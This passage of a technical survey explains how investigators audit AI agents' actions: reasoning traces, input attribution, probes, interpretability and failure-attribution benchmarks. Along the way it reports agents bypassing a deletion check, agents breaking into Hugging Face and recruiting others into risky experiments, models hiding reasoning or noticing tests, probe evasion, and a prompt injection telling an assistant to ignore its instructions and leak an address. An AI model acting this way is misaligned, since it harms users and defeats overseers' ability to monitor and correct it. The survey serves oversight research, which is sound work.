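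Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning by changing that reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning traces short and inserted mistakes into them. Young reports that they found the effect on the answer varied substantially by task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors and checks whether the model's continuation follows them. It links the causal role of the reasoning to task difficulty.

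Two recent experiments on agents fit this account. *Project Ariadne* (2026) forced an agent to start from the premise that humans have not caused climate change. Its final answer barely changed, scoring 0.97 out of 1 for similarity to the original. The model presumably knew the standard answer already and didn't need the reasoning to reach it. But this was a single question about common knowledge, so it provides little evidence about how an agent diagnoses a network fault.

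*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) found the opposite in tasks where an agent had to respect a lock that forbade certain commands. Reasoning written at the current step accounted for most of the reduction in forbidden commands, even when the researchers removed all earlier reasoning. When they swapped in different reasoning, the agent's action followed the replacement. The agent had to combine the events of the run to work out whether the lock applied, and that kind of inference seems to require written reasoning.

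In the same experiment, changing only the statements about the lock rarely changed the action. The action seemed to follow the trace's conclusion about what to do, not the reasons given for it. If an agent writes "the volume is unused, so I will delete it", the claim that the volume is unused may have no effect on the deletion. An engineer who corrected that claim might find that the agent deleted the volume anyway.

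More reasoning doesn't always leave a better record. Gema and colleagues found that when they raised the reasoning effort, undisclosed tailoring fell in OpenAI's two open-weight models but barely changed in DeepSeek V4 Pro. Researchers have also shown that models can conceal parts of their reasoning from people who read it.

On this evidence, an agent's reasoning is most useful as an explanation when the action took several steps to work out, and least useful when the model could have chosen the action with little thought. Many destructive commands require little thought, such as deleting a volume that a document describes as unused.

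### The dispute over logging reasoning

The 2026 Singapore Consensus advises developers to log reasoning traces, including the plans an agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues left reasoning out of the Flight Recorder. They argue that traces vary across providers and model versions and raise concerns about privacy and intellectual property, and that providers' contracts may forbid customers to log them.

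They are right that reasoning traces are unstable, as the change between Claude versions shows, but this is a better reason to label the text than to discard it. An engineer can learn from a trace even if next year's model writes in a different style. The contractual objection is serious where it applies, and an operator has to read its own contract to find out whether it does. Privacy is also a real concern, since a model may repeat personal data from its context in its reasoning.

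Providers of the leading hosted models generally don't share the raw reasoning trace, so a company that builds an agent on one of these models can't log it. A summary may leave out a plan the model rejected. The Consensus's advice is therefore practical mainly for those using open-weight models and for the providers themselves.

Gema and colleagues measured how much a model's reasoning helps a reviewer judge from transcripts whether the model tailored its answer to a user's preference. Their measure is the chance that the reviewer gives a tailored answer a higher score than an untailored one, so guessing scores 0.5. With the reasoning included, GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 0.71 and 0.73 as the reviewer. The reasoning added only 0.01 to 0.02 when the clue to the preference was in the user's message, and no detectable amount when the clue came from a tool. A weaker reviewer, GPT-4o-mini, gained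 0.02 to 0.03 in every condition. These gains are small, but the reviewer could already see both the clue and the answer in this task. Reasoning would probably add more when the relevant evidence is hard to find in a run of several hundred steps.

Engineers lose the most if nobody logs the reasoning. In the vol-1 case, the trace might show that the model misread the runbook, in which case the engineer might make the runbook clearer. Or it might show that the model found vol-1 in use and picked vol-7 as a substitute, in which case the engineer might add a rule against substitutions. Either explanation could be wrong, but the engineer can test it by changing the runbook and running that step many times. Without the trace, the engineer has to think of possible explanations before testing any.

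Auditors lose less, because they can check the shop's approval rule without the reasoning. The reasoning matters more for rules about purpose, such as the one that allows deleting customer data only at a customer's request. For these rules, the auditor should treat what the trace mentions differently from what it omits.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that an instruction hidden in a document influenced an agent's action, and that reasoning traces mention such an influence 70% of the time when it is present and never when it is absent. If the trace doesn't mention it, the probability falls to 23% (0.3 ÷ 1.3). At the 35.5% rate that Young found for claims about a model's earlier answers, it would fall only to 39%. These rates come from multiple-choice questions, so they are at best a rough guide for agents. Even so, an auditor who clears an agent because its trace doesn't mention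 an influence is relying on weak evidence.

A trace that contains something incriminating is much stronger evidence, especially if the actions match it. If the model wrote that a check would block the deletion and that a general command line would avoid the check, and the next entry shows that command, the auditor can reasonably conclude that the agent bypassed a control. The evaluation organisation METR used raw traces in this way in 2026 when it analysed a large group of interacting agents and, according to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), reported that some had recruited others into risky experiments. The paper also cautions that a trace may not be a valid derivation even when the final answer is correct, so investigators still have to check each step against the recorded actions.

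Logging a model's reasoning could backfire if the model wrote less candidly when it knew someone would read it. Gema and colleagues tested this by telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning. The gap between tool results and user messages changed by at most 7 percentage points and clearly widened for only one model. This is mildly reassuring, but they tried only one wording, and a notice in a prompt is very different from training a model to produce reasoning that reviewers like.

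Operators who can obtain the agent's reasoning should probably log it, but keep it out of the decision record. The recorder can put a digest of the text in that record and the full text in a separate store with tighter access and a shorter retention period. An engineer could then read the reasoning soon after a failure, and an auditor could later use the digest to confirm that nobody had rewritten it. If the operator deletes the text on schedule, the auditor can still reach a verdict on the approval rule from the eight fields.

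## Explaining decisions from the model's inputs and internal activity

An engineer can investigate an action without relying on what the model wrote about it, including its reasoning trace. One approach is to change the context and measure how the probability of the action changes. Another is to examine the numbers the model computes while producing its output. Both usually need more access than customers of a hosted model have.

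### Dividing the credit for one tool call

Input attribution gives each part of a model's input a share of the credit for its output. Many methods use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are items in the context, and the winnings are the increase in an action's probability.

Suppose an operations agent reads a ticket about a slow website and a runbook on slow websites, then calls a tool to restart the service. An engineer who can read the model's probabilities tries the same step with each combination of the two items:

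| Items in the context | Probability of "restart the service" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Ticket only | 0.3 |
| Runbook only | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Let N be the set of n items, and v(S) the probability when the context contains only the items in S. The Shapley value of item i is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is what item i adds to S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the items in S come before i. Two items have only two orders, so each weight is ½:

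φ_ticket = ½ (0.3 − 0.1) + ½ (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.3

φ_runbook = ½ (0.5 − 0.1) + ½ (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5

The shares add up to 0.8, the full increase from 0.1 to 0.9. Deleting only the ticket lowers the result by 0.4, and deleting only the runbook lowers it by 0.6. These drops add up to 1.0 because 0.2 of the increase appears only when both items are present, so this method counts it twice. The Shapley formula splits that 0.2 evenly between the two items.

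If the restart was a mistake, the engineer should probably check the runbook first. The shares don't show whether the model misread the runbook or followed it correctly.

The number of trials needed to calculate Shapley values exactly doubles with each added item. Two items need four trials, but 20 need about a million. *AgentSHAP* (2025) therefore estimates the Shapley values of an agent's tools from a random sample of tool combinations.

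### Why agents strain these methods

Researchers designed Shapley-based methods for models that make one prediction from a fixed set of inputs. Zhu and colleagues argue that SHAP, the best-known of these methods, does not work when applied to the parts of an agent, such as perception, planning and tools. SHAP requires a meaningful result for every combination of parts, but an agent without perception fails. If an agent needs all three parts to do anything, the formula gives each a third of the credit, which does not help identify the part that went wrong.

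This objection is weaker for items in the context, because a model still assigns probabilities when the ticket is missing. But context items depend on each other too. If the agent reads the runbook at step 3 and copies its advice into a plan at step 5, deleting the runbook at step 20 may change almost nothing, because the plan still contains the advice. The runbook would then get a share near zero even though the advice came from it.

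Zhu and colleagues describe a similar delay between an error and the failure it causes. A perception error at step t might limit the model's reasoning at t+2, influence its choice of tool at t+4 and cause a visible failure at t+7. An explanation of the final action covers only the last of these steps. They add that different parts of an agent produce different kinds of explanation, such as highlighted pixels, weights on words and lists of commands, which have no common scale. When many users' runs share the same resources, an investigator must also determine whether a failure came from a bad decision or from competition with another run.

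Some causes are outside the model. For example, the storage tool added the "force = true" option to the deletion of vol-7, so no analysis of the model could reveal where that option came from.

### Tracing an action through a whole run

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, adapted input attribution to the order of events in a run. They reveal the run to the model one component at a time (a message, a tool result, a memory) and measure how much each one raises the log-probability of the final action a:

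g_i = log p(a | C_1, …, C_i) − log p(a | C_1, …, C_{i−1})

The next step is to score each sentence in the components with the largest gains. A sentence scores highly if removing it makes the action less likely and the sentence alone makes the action likely.

In one test, a personal assistant read an email containing hidden instructions and leaked the user's address. The method traced the leak to the email, and then to the sentence telling the assistant to ignore its previous instructions. In another test, a financial assistant told to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method gave its highest score to an earlier message in which the user said that an expensive laptop had helped earn $800. A search for errors would not have found this message, because nothing in the run had failed.

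The method's top-ranked sentence matched human annotators' choices 94% of the time, compared with 81% for deleting one sentence at a time. The test covered only eight runs of one model, so the gap could come from a couple of items. The score also measures agreement with careful annotators, who were judging which sentences probably influenced the model and could be wrong.

The scores also depend on the formula. In the restart example, if the agent read the ticket first, the ticket tripled the probability from 0.1 to 0.3 and the runbook tripled it again to 0.9. Qian and colleagues' gains would be about 1.1 for each document, while the Shapley shares are 0.3 for the ticket and 0.5 for the runbook. If the agent read the runbook first, the gains would be about 1.6 for the runbook and 0.6 for the ticket. An auditor who receives an "influence score" should ask how the analyst calculated it.

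Qian and colleagues' method requires the acting model's probabilities. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement by using small open-weight models as stand-ins. Their method also takes the auditor's question as an input, because different parts of an action can have different sources. When an airline's agent cancels a booking, for example, the decision to cancel may rest on a policy, while the booking number came from the customer's message. An earlier benchmark, *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), has one reference attribution per action, which Liu and colleagues think leaves unclear what the auditor wants to explain.

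The stand-in model receives the run's history and a choice between the real action and an alternative without the detail in question. The software calculates how sensitive that choice is to each word of the history and gives extra weight to words related to the auditor's question. This takes two forward passes (runs of the model over the text) and one backward pass to calculate the sensitivities, while methods that repeatedly delete parts of the history took about 41 to 64 forward passes.

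Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 questions and tested the complete system on 1,041 of them. The system, which combined three small models and used another language model to settle disagreements, found the correct source for 64.5% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the whole run, found it for 60.4%, though the newest models might well do better. The system recovered the exact steps between the source and the action only about 30% of the time, so its output is a list of leads for a person to check.

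Some stand-in models ranked the sources better than the model that had taken the action. This helps auditors of closed models, but it suggests that the method finds text relevant to an action, which may not be the text the acting model used. Liu and colleagues say their results don't establish causal mechanisms inside that model. In the vol-1 case, the method might find where "vol-7" first appeared, but not why the model chose it over the volume in the runbook.

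### Probes

To answer that question, an investigator might look inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers called activations. Researchers have three main ways to make these vectors readable:

| Method | Input | Output | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | An activation vector | A score for one property chosen in advance | New labelled examples; changing the activity and observing the behaviour |
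| Features and circuits | Activation vectors from one or more layers | A list of active features, or a map of their effects on each other | Rebuilding the original vector; switching features on or off |
| Translation into text | An activation vector | A description or an example text | Rebuilding the vector from the text; running the text through the model |

A probe is a small classifier. For an activation vector h, a typical one calculates

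score = σ(w · h + b)

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. To build a probe for hijacked agents, researchers would collect activations from runs where the model obeyed instructions hidden in a document and from runs where it ignored them. They would then choose w and b to separate the two groups. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and a simple way to get one is to subtract one group's average from the other's.

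A probe can detect information that the model never uses. Researchers can test for this by steering, which means adding or removing the direction the probe found while the model runs. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes such a test from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. The model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, but in over 80% of them its output expressed suspicion that it was being tested. When researchers steered it away from directions that seemed to represent this suspicion, the misbehaviour rate was between 0% and 5% in most settings and reached 8% or 9% at most. Steering with random directions had no such effect.

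This is good evidence that the directions affected behaviour, but it isn't evidence of scheming, since even the worst steered version did no worse than the previous model, at about 11%. Anthropic thinks recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles.

Probes also detect only what someone has thought to look for, and they can fail in new conditions. Henry cites a 2021 study in which a neuron seemed to represent one simple concept until the researchers tried another dataset. A probe trained on chat conversations therefore needs testing again on server logs. Henry also cites work by Bailey and colleagues, who reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, although they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training.

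### Features and circuits

A sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to choose a property in advance. It rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

f = max(0, W h + b)

ĥ = V f + c

Training keeps the rebuilt vector ĥ close to h while leaving most entries of f at zero. Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature and label the feature accordingly, such as "disk is full". To find a circuit, they trace how features in one layer affect features in later layers and the output.

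Interpreting the features on every token produces far too much material for someone reading an agent's run. If 50 features are active on each token, a 500-token message yields 25,000 activations to interpret, and many of them concern grammar. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, average the activations over a whole message before finding features, which would leave about 50. When asked to compare the averaged features with ordinary ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the averaged features as the better description of the message 77% of the time. But they were less useful for picking out the right message from ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for ordinary features. Averaging helps an investigator see what a message is about but loses details, presumably including ones such as the name of a volume. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, and they come from a small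 model.

Researchers have begun to use features to explain tool calls. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) reduced long agent prompts to pairs that differ in a single verb. Replacing "write" with "discuss" reliably changed the model's decision from calling a tool to answering directly. The surrounding instructions and tool descriptions made a tool call the default, and verbs such as "discuss" activated features that suppressed it. An engineer could use this finding to work out why an agent acts when the user only wanted advice, but it is far from sufficient to explain why an agent chose vol-7 after 40 steps.

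Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding whole models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that individual neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable, although most of the field had dismissed them as too tangled to study. In one of the paper's results, reported in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. This is encouraging, but the remaining 8% could still be far more than a person can read for a single decision. The same post notes that nobody outside the companies that build closed models knows whether the techniques work on them.

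### Turning activity into text

The newest methods train a language model to describe in words what an activation vector represents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the model under study. They train one copy to turn a vector into a description and the other to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The two copies are trained together to make the rebuilt vector as close as possible to the original.

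Anthropic used this method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The team also checked its case studies with independent methods. These checks matter because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so a description might contain details that help the second copy rebuild the vector but mislead a person.

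*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) describes a more direct check. Feng's system writes an example text that should produce activations close to a given direction. Anyone with the original model can run the text through it and measure how closely the activations match that direction. The examples activated 89% of the sparse-autoencoder features that Feng held back for testing. The investigator still has to work out what the example has in common with the agent's situation.

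*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens. It lists concepts that the model is ready to put into words at a given point, including some that never reach its output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) published an improved version, with its code, in *Circuits Updates*. In the vol-1 case, an engineer could look for concepts such as "in use" or "substitute" just before the model proposed vol-7. Finding "substitute" would support one explanation for the proposal, which the engineer could test by steering the model away from that concept.

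### Anthropic's change of direction in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activity into text is proving tractable. The team has also put significant effort into investigating unwanted behaviour, because such behaviour often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted or what in its context drove the decision. Lindsey also wants to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

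Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar turn away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Because two leading teams have lowered their ambitions, an auditor shouldn't expect a complete mechanistic explanation of an agent's decision soon.

When hijacking is rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it catches most hijacked steps. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of hijacked steps and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones, and one step in 1,000 is hijacked. Out of 100,000 steps, it would flag 90 hijacked ones and 999 normal ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real. That may be good enough for choosing which runs a person should read, but a single alarm doesn't justify blaming an agent.

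Lindsey also explains that this work has become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. Logged reasoning may therefore explain less of what future agents do, and investigators will have more need to read the agents' activations.

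### What an auditor can use, and what to save

Most companies that deploy agents on closed models can't read the activations or run any of these three methods. Their auditors can use stand-in models, as Liu and colleagues do, to find the parts of a long run worth examining. If the provider still offers the same model version, auditors can also remove a document from the context and test whether the action changes. Henry suggests running a smaller open-weight model on the same inputs and reading its activations, but acknowledges that this is only a proxy. The smaller model's activations might reveal that a document contains a suspicious instruction, but they can't show that the closed model detected it.

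Even investigators with unusual access may be unable to examine the model itself. Henry reports that METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had about 1,300 transcripts but couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. According to Henry, the words "activation" and "interpretability" don't appear in METR's 91-page report.

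Henry argues that nobody could save everything a model computes, and the arithmetic supports this. If a model has 60 layers and produces a vector of 5,000 two-byte numbers at each one, these activations take up 600 kilobytes per token, or 60 gigabytes for a run of 100,000 tokens. The tokens themselves take up less than a megabyte.

Fortunately, an operator with an open-weight model doesn't need to save the activations. Anyone with the exact tokens and the same weights can calculate them again, apart from small rounding differences. The randomness that makes it hard to reproduce an agent's behaviour doesn't matter here, because the engineer feeds in the tokens that the model actually produced. The operator should therefore keep:

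- the full token sequence at each step, including system instructions, tool results and the model's reasoning
- a copy of the weights, with a digest and any later fine-tuning
- the software version and numerical settings used to run the model
- any steering or other changes made to the activations during the run

An ordinary transcript may not be enough to reproduce the model's activations, because the software that formats messages for the model can change between versions. The same transcript can then become different tokens, which give different activations.

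With a closed model, the operator can save the requests, responses, model version and any encrypted reasoning that the provider returns. Only the provider can keep the weights and examine the model's internal activity. A company that uses agents for dangerous work should ask for a contract requiring the provider to keep retired weights for as long as the audit trail is kept, and to analyse specified steps after a serious incident. It could also ask for probe scores during the run, which would take up only a few bytes per step. An auditor would need to know which probe produced each score and how often that probe gives false alarms on similar work. The auditor couldn't use the scores later to look for a property that no probe had measured.

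## Finding the step where a run went wrong

Before investigators can use a model's reasoning or activations to explain an action, they have to know which action to explain. Finding it in a run of several hundred steps is called failure attribution. This can be done at the agent level, by identifying the component that caused the failure, or at the step level, by identifying where in the run that happened. Steps are harder to identify than agents because there are usually more of them. A random guess among three agents is right a third of the time, but the agent at fault may have acted 20 times.

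### Which step counts

Suppose the shop's checkout starts returning errors two minutes after vol-7 is deleted. These are the first visible errors, but the checkout itself is not at fault. In agents' runs, the first visible error is often not the root error. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) classifies 391 errors in agents' traces by their role. It found that 33.2% were root errors, while 39.6% had spread from an earlier error and 27.1% had amplified one.

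Researchers use at least three rules for choosing the step that counts, and the rules give different answers for vol-7:

| Rule | Step in the vol-7 run |
|---|---|
| The earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run | The proposal to delete vol-7 without checking it for recent writes |
| The earliest point at which failure is inevitable | The forced deletion |
| Every contributing mistake that nobody later corrected | Both of these steps |

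The first rule comes from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use the second, which they write roughly as

t* = min { t : every possible continuation of the first t steps fails }

Under this rule, blame can fall on the agent that should have caught a mistake rather than the agent that made it. If an agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to notice two steps later, the verifier's step is the decisive one. In the vol-7 run, the storage system's check would have blocked an ordinary deletion even after the engineer approved it, so the failure became inevitable only when the tool skipped that check.

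Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prefer the third rule in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*. They argue that errors in complex tasks often compound, and that annotators can rarely verify that fixing one step would have saved the run. This rule seems the most useful for repairs, since the shop had several things to fix. But none of the three rules identifies the shop's outdated runbook, because it went out of date before the run began.

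### What annotators and models find in full traces

Who&When contains 184 failures labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step, but its traces include only what the agents wrote, not what they read. TRAIL, another benchmark from 2025, labels errors in individual spans. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports more than one labelled error in 81.1% of the 143 TRAIL traces examined.

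Chen and colleagues built the TraceElephant benchmark to fill in the missing inputs. They ran three systems: Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task; Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team; and SWE-Agent, a single software engineering agent whose modules count as components. Middleware recorded every request to the model and every response. Of the 380 runs, 220 failed.

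Experts then labelled each failure independently. Their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on the step where the run went wrong, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion. The "correct" step is therefore partly a negotiated judgment, and a model that disagrees with it isn't always wrong.

The best method that only read the traces was an agent that could move around a trace and look up details. It identified the right component in 65.9% of failures and the right step in 30.3%. It had access to the correct answer to the task, which an engineer often doesn't have. Without that answer, its scores fell to 59.1% and 26.1%.

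Removing the agents' inputs and the metadata (such as their configuration and the system's design) reduced step accuracy from 0.30 to 0.17. Removing only the inputs reduced it to 0.19, so the inputs accounted for most of the loss. Agent accuracy fell less, from 0.66 to 0.54. Chen and colleagues explain that a list of outputs shows the order of events but not what information each component had when it acted. The tested models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, are old, and newer ones may well score higher. Missing inputs will probably still reduce accuracy, because newer models won't have the unrecorded text either.

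Early mistakes can be harder to find than later ones. In Magentic-One's runs, the method found 52% of the decisive steps that occurred in the last third of the run, but only 8% of those in the first third. A bad plan can look reasonable until a search based on it finds nothing. The other two systems did not show this pattern.

### Knowing that a run failed and knowing where

In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) tested how much of a trace a model needs. They generated runs in which a chain of components has to update one record, such as a support ticket. In a faulty run, one component passes on a reference that is valid but points to the wrong record. Nothing fails at that point. Several steps later, another component looks up the reference, the update succeeds on the wrong record, and a final check reports the mismatch.

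With full traces, five models named the step that introduced the fault in 33.8% (Qwen 3.7 Max) to 97.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5) of 216 faulty runs. Zhu and Pu also reduced the same traces to three coarse views. One kept mainly metadata, and the other two kept fields that fit OpenTelemetry or OpenInference, a related set of conventions for AI applications. The models still scored at least 99.5% on detecting failures, but no model named the right step in more than 0.5% of runs with any of these views. Nearly all their answers pointed to the mistaken update, which was a symptom of the fault.

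Much of this contrast is built into the design. The faulty runs come in pairs that differ only in which component chose the wrong reference, and the coarse views leave out the content of that choice. The two runs in a pair should therefore look identical in those views, so the same answer can be right for only one of them, and no model could reliably score above 50%. The models scored far below that because they picked the most visible event.

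The near-perfect detection also follows from the test setup, because the final check marks the run as failed and the coarse views keep that mark. Many real failures have no such mark. Naagarajan and Streif studied customer-service agents that often stopped early with a polite reply and no error. A language model used as a judge labeled 99% of the agents' runs as failures, and its confidence separated failures from successes no better than chance.

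The "OpenTelemetry-compatible" view may also not represent real deployments well. Zhu and Pu derived it from the conventions, using a conservative set of generic fields, and gave the OpenInference view the same fields. OpenTelemetry makes recording the text of prompts and outputs optional, so the view is plausible for an operator who keeps the default settings but too pessimistic for one who has turned that text on.

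The high scores on full traces don't carry over to natural failures either. On 218 of the TraceElephant failures, the same five models named the right step 9.6% to 24.3% of the time. These scores are lower than the 30.3% that Chen and colleagues reported with older models, possibly because Zhu and Pu removed some of the inputs when they cut the middle out of long requests.

More detail didn't always help. When Zhu and Pu hid tool inputs and state changes but kept the decisions, four of the five models did as well or better, perhaps because they had fewer late events to distract them. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that filtering out irrelevant steps beforehand raised GPT-5's step accuracy by 13.6 percentage points. But a filter can discard the step that matters. The filter in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) kept the critical step in 42.0% of 869 runs, compared with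 14.2% for a random selection of the same size. An engineer who uses a filter should therefore keep the full trace.

An auditor should worry more about how models behave when the evidence runs out. Zhu and Pu gave the models pairs of traces that were identical but had different origins, and told them to answer "insufficient evidence" in such cases. This is the same verdict as the ⊥ that an auditor must return when a record lacks a needed field. In the harder version, where the traces still contained plenty of detail, the models often named a single step anyway:

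| Model | Unsupported answers | After a prompt to rule out alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

However, the stricter prompt raised the share of cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol withheld an answer it could have given, from 24.3% to 34.0%. Anyone who plans to use a model as an investigator can run a similar test with little effort, by deleting the decisive record from a few solved cases and checking whether the model still names a faulty step.

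### Guessing the last step

A method may score high at finding the failing step without reading the trace. Naagarajan and Streif tested a rule that always names the last step. On three sets of runs by customer-service agents, the rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, and it beat every other method they tried on those sets.

The rule works because of how researchers label these runs. In most of the failures, the agent gave up while the task was still possible, so by convention researchers label the step where it gave up, which is at or near the end. To find out how often a run contained a point of no return, Naagarajan and Streif checked, after each change the agent made to the database, whether the correct sequence of actions for the task could still produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained a change that ruled this out. On failures of this kind, guessing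 by position did little better than chance.

They propose reporting a method's lift instead of its accuracy:

lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best positional rule

Each positional rule always picks the same step, either the first, the middle or the last. In the set where the last-step rule scores 96%, a vendor's tool that found the labelled step in 70% of runs would have a lift of −26 percentage points.

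Positional guesses are much weaker on Who&When, which has a set of short runs by automatically generated systems and a set of longer runs by hand-crafted ones. The best positional rule scores 16% on the first set and 12% on the second, while the best published methods reach 52% and 28%, so some methods do learn something from the content of the runs. But the original Who&When paper's best result on the hand-crafted set was 8.8%, which is lower than the score from always naming the last step.

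Some apparent failures of model judges occur because the judge misunderstands the question. In one set of runs, the judge Mistral-Small-24B found the labelled step 41% of the time. When Naagarajan and Streif told it that the decisive step of an abandoned task is where the agent gives up, its score rose to 85%. An operator who asks a model to find "the step that caused the failure" should state the rule for choosing that step.

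Shortcuts of this kind also exist for tasks other than finding a step. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for spotting permissions that an agent doesn't need. In one of its six sources, the needed permission always came first in the list, so a rule that used only the order found all 510 unneeded permissions without a false alarm.

### How a model settles on a step

Newer models have improved on the early Who&When results. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked 12 models to name the failing step from a transcript. GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest on the short runs, which average nine steps, at 52.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the long runs, which average 29 steps, at 39.3%. The scores on the long runs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests a test set of 28 runs. If so,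 Opus 4.8 beat the runners-up, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, by one run.

The same team trained probes to pick out the failing step from the activations of seven small open-weight models, then compared the probes' choices with the models' own answers. On the short runs, Qwen 7B named the right step at most 14.3% of the time, while the probe found it 47.6% of the time. The team concludes that the models have information about the failing step that does not appear in their answers.

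To test this, they looked for attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens. Some heads focused on the failing step, and others strongly affected the answer. When the team used the step the first group focused on to steer the second group, Qwen 7B's accuracy rose to 30.2%. This supports their explanation, since the intervention needed no labels once they had identified the heads.

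The comparison between probes and answers favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled failures while the prompted models had only instructions. The probes could therefore learn the annotators' habits, including where in a run they tend to put the label. Position probably isn't the whole explanation, because the probe scored about three times as high as always naming the first step would. The largest probed model has only 7 billion parameters, and the gap may be smaller in the models engineers would use.

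Yeh and colleagues trained a small network on about 100 successful runs, without labelled failures, and used it to flag steps in failed runs that departed from the usual pattern. The network's F1 score, which accounts for both missed steps and false alarms, was 0.435, compared with 0.181 for GPT-5. It took 7 milliseconds per run, not counting the time to extract activations, while GPT-5 took about 40 seconds. But GPT-5 was a weak baseline, since choosing a step at random scored 0.255, and two standard anomaly detectors each scored 0.411. An operator could get most of the benefit from an off-the-shelf detector if the activations are available.

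### Testing a diagnosis by replay

Replay tests whether changing a suspected step would have changed the outcome, whereas a model's agreement with an annotator's label shows only that both chose the same step. The investigator restores the system to its state just before the step, substitutes a different action and lets the same agent carry on. If the run now succeeds, the new action may be the reason, or the agent may have had better luck on the second attempt.

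Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, control for luck with a placebo. They restore the same state, repeat the agent's original action and let it continue from there. If a′ is the replacement for action a_t, the diagnosis scores

ρ(t, a′) = share of runs that succeed after a′ − share that succeed after a_t

with five continuations for each. The placebo is important. When Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and repeated the original action, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. An engineer who changed a step and saw the run succeed once could easily credit a change that did nothing.

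The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online retailer. In one run, an agent issued refunds for late deliveries, but its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models that diagnosed this run picked step 43, where the agent sent the email, and rewrote the message. For seven of the nine, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five placebo continuations, a score of 80 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the refund at step 42 and changed the amount. None of its continuations succeeded, while three of the five placebo continuations did, so it scored −60.

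Over 62 failures, Grok 4.7 had the highest average score, at 51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at 32.3. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the Claude models might have done better at their highest reasoning setting, which raised Haiku's score to 47.4. There were five failures that no model repaired. Canale and Soulis kept only tasks on which the agent failed at least two of three attempts, so the results may not apply to rare failures.

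Scoring by replay and scoring by labels can rank the same models differently. GPT-6 Astra would have come first if Canale and Soulis had scored each model by how often it chose the step most other models chose, but its repairs ranked eighth. The shortcut of always choosing the last step also stopped working. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it could choose any step and 28.1 when it had to change the last one.

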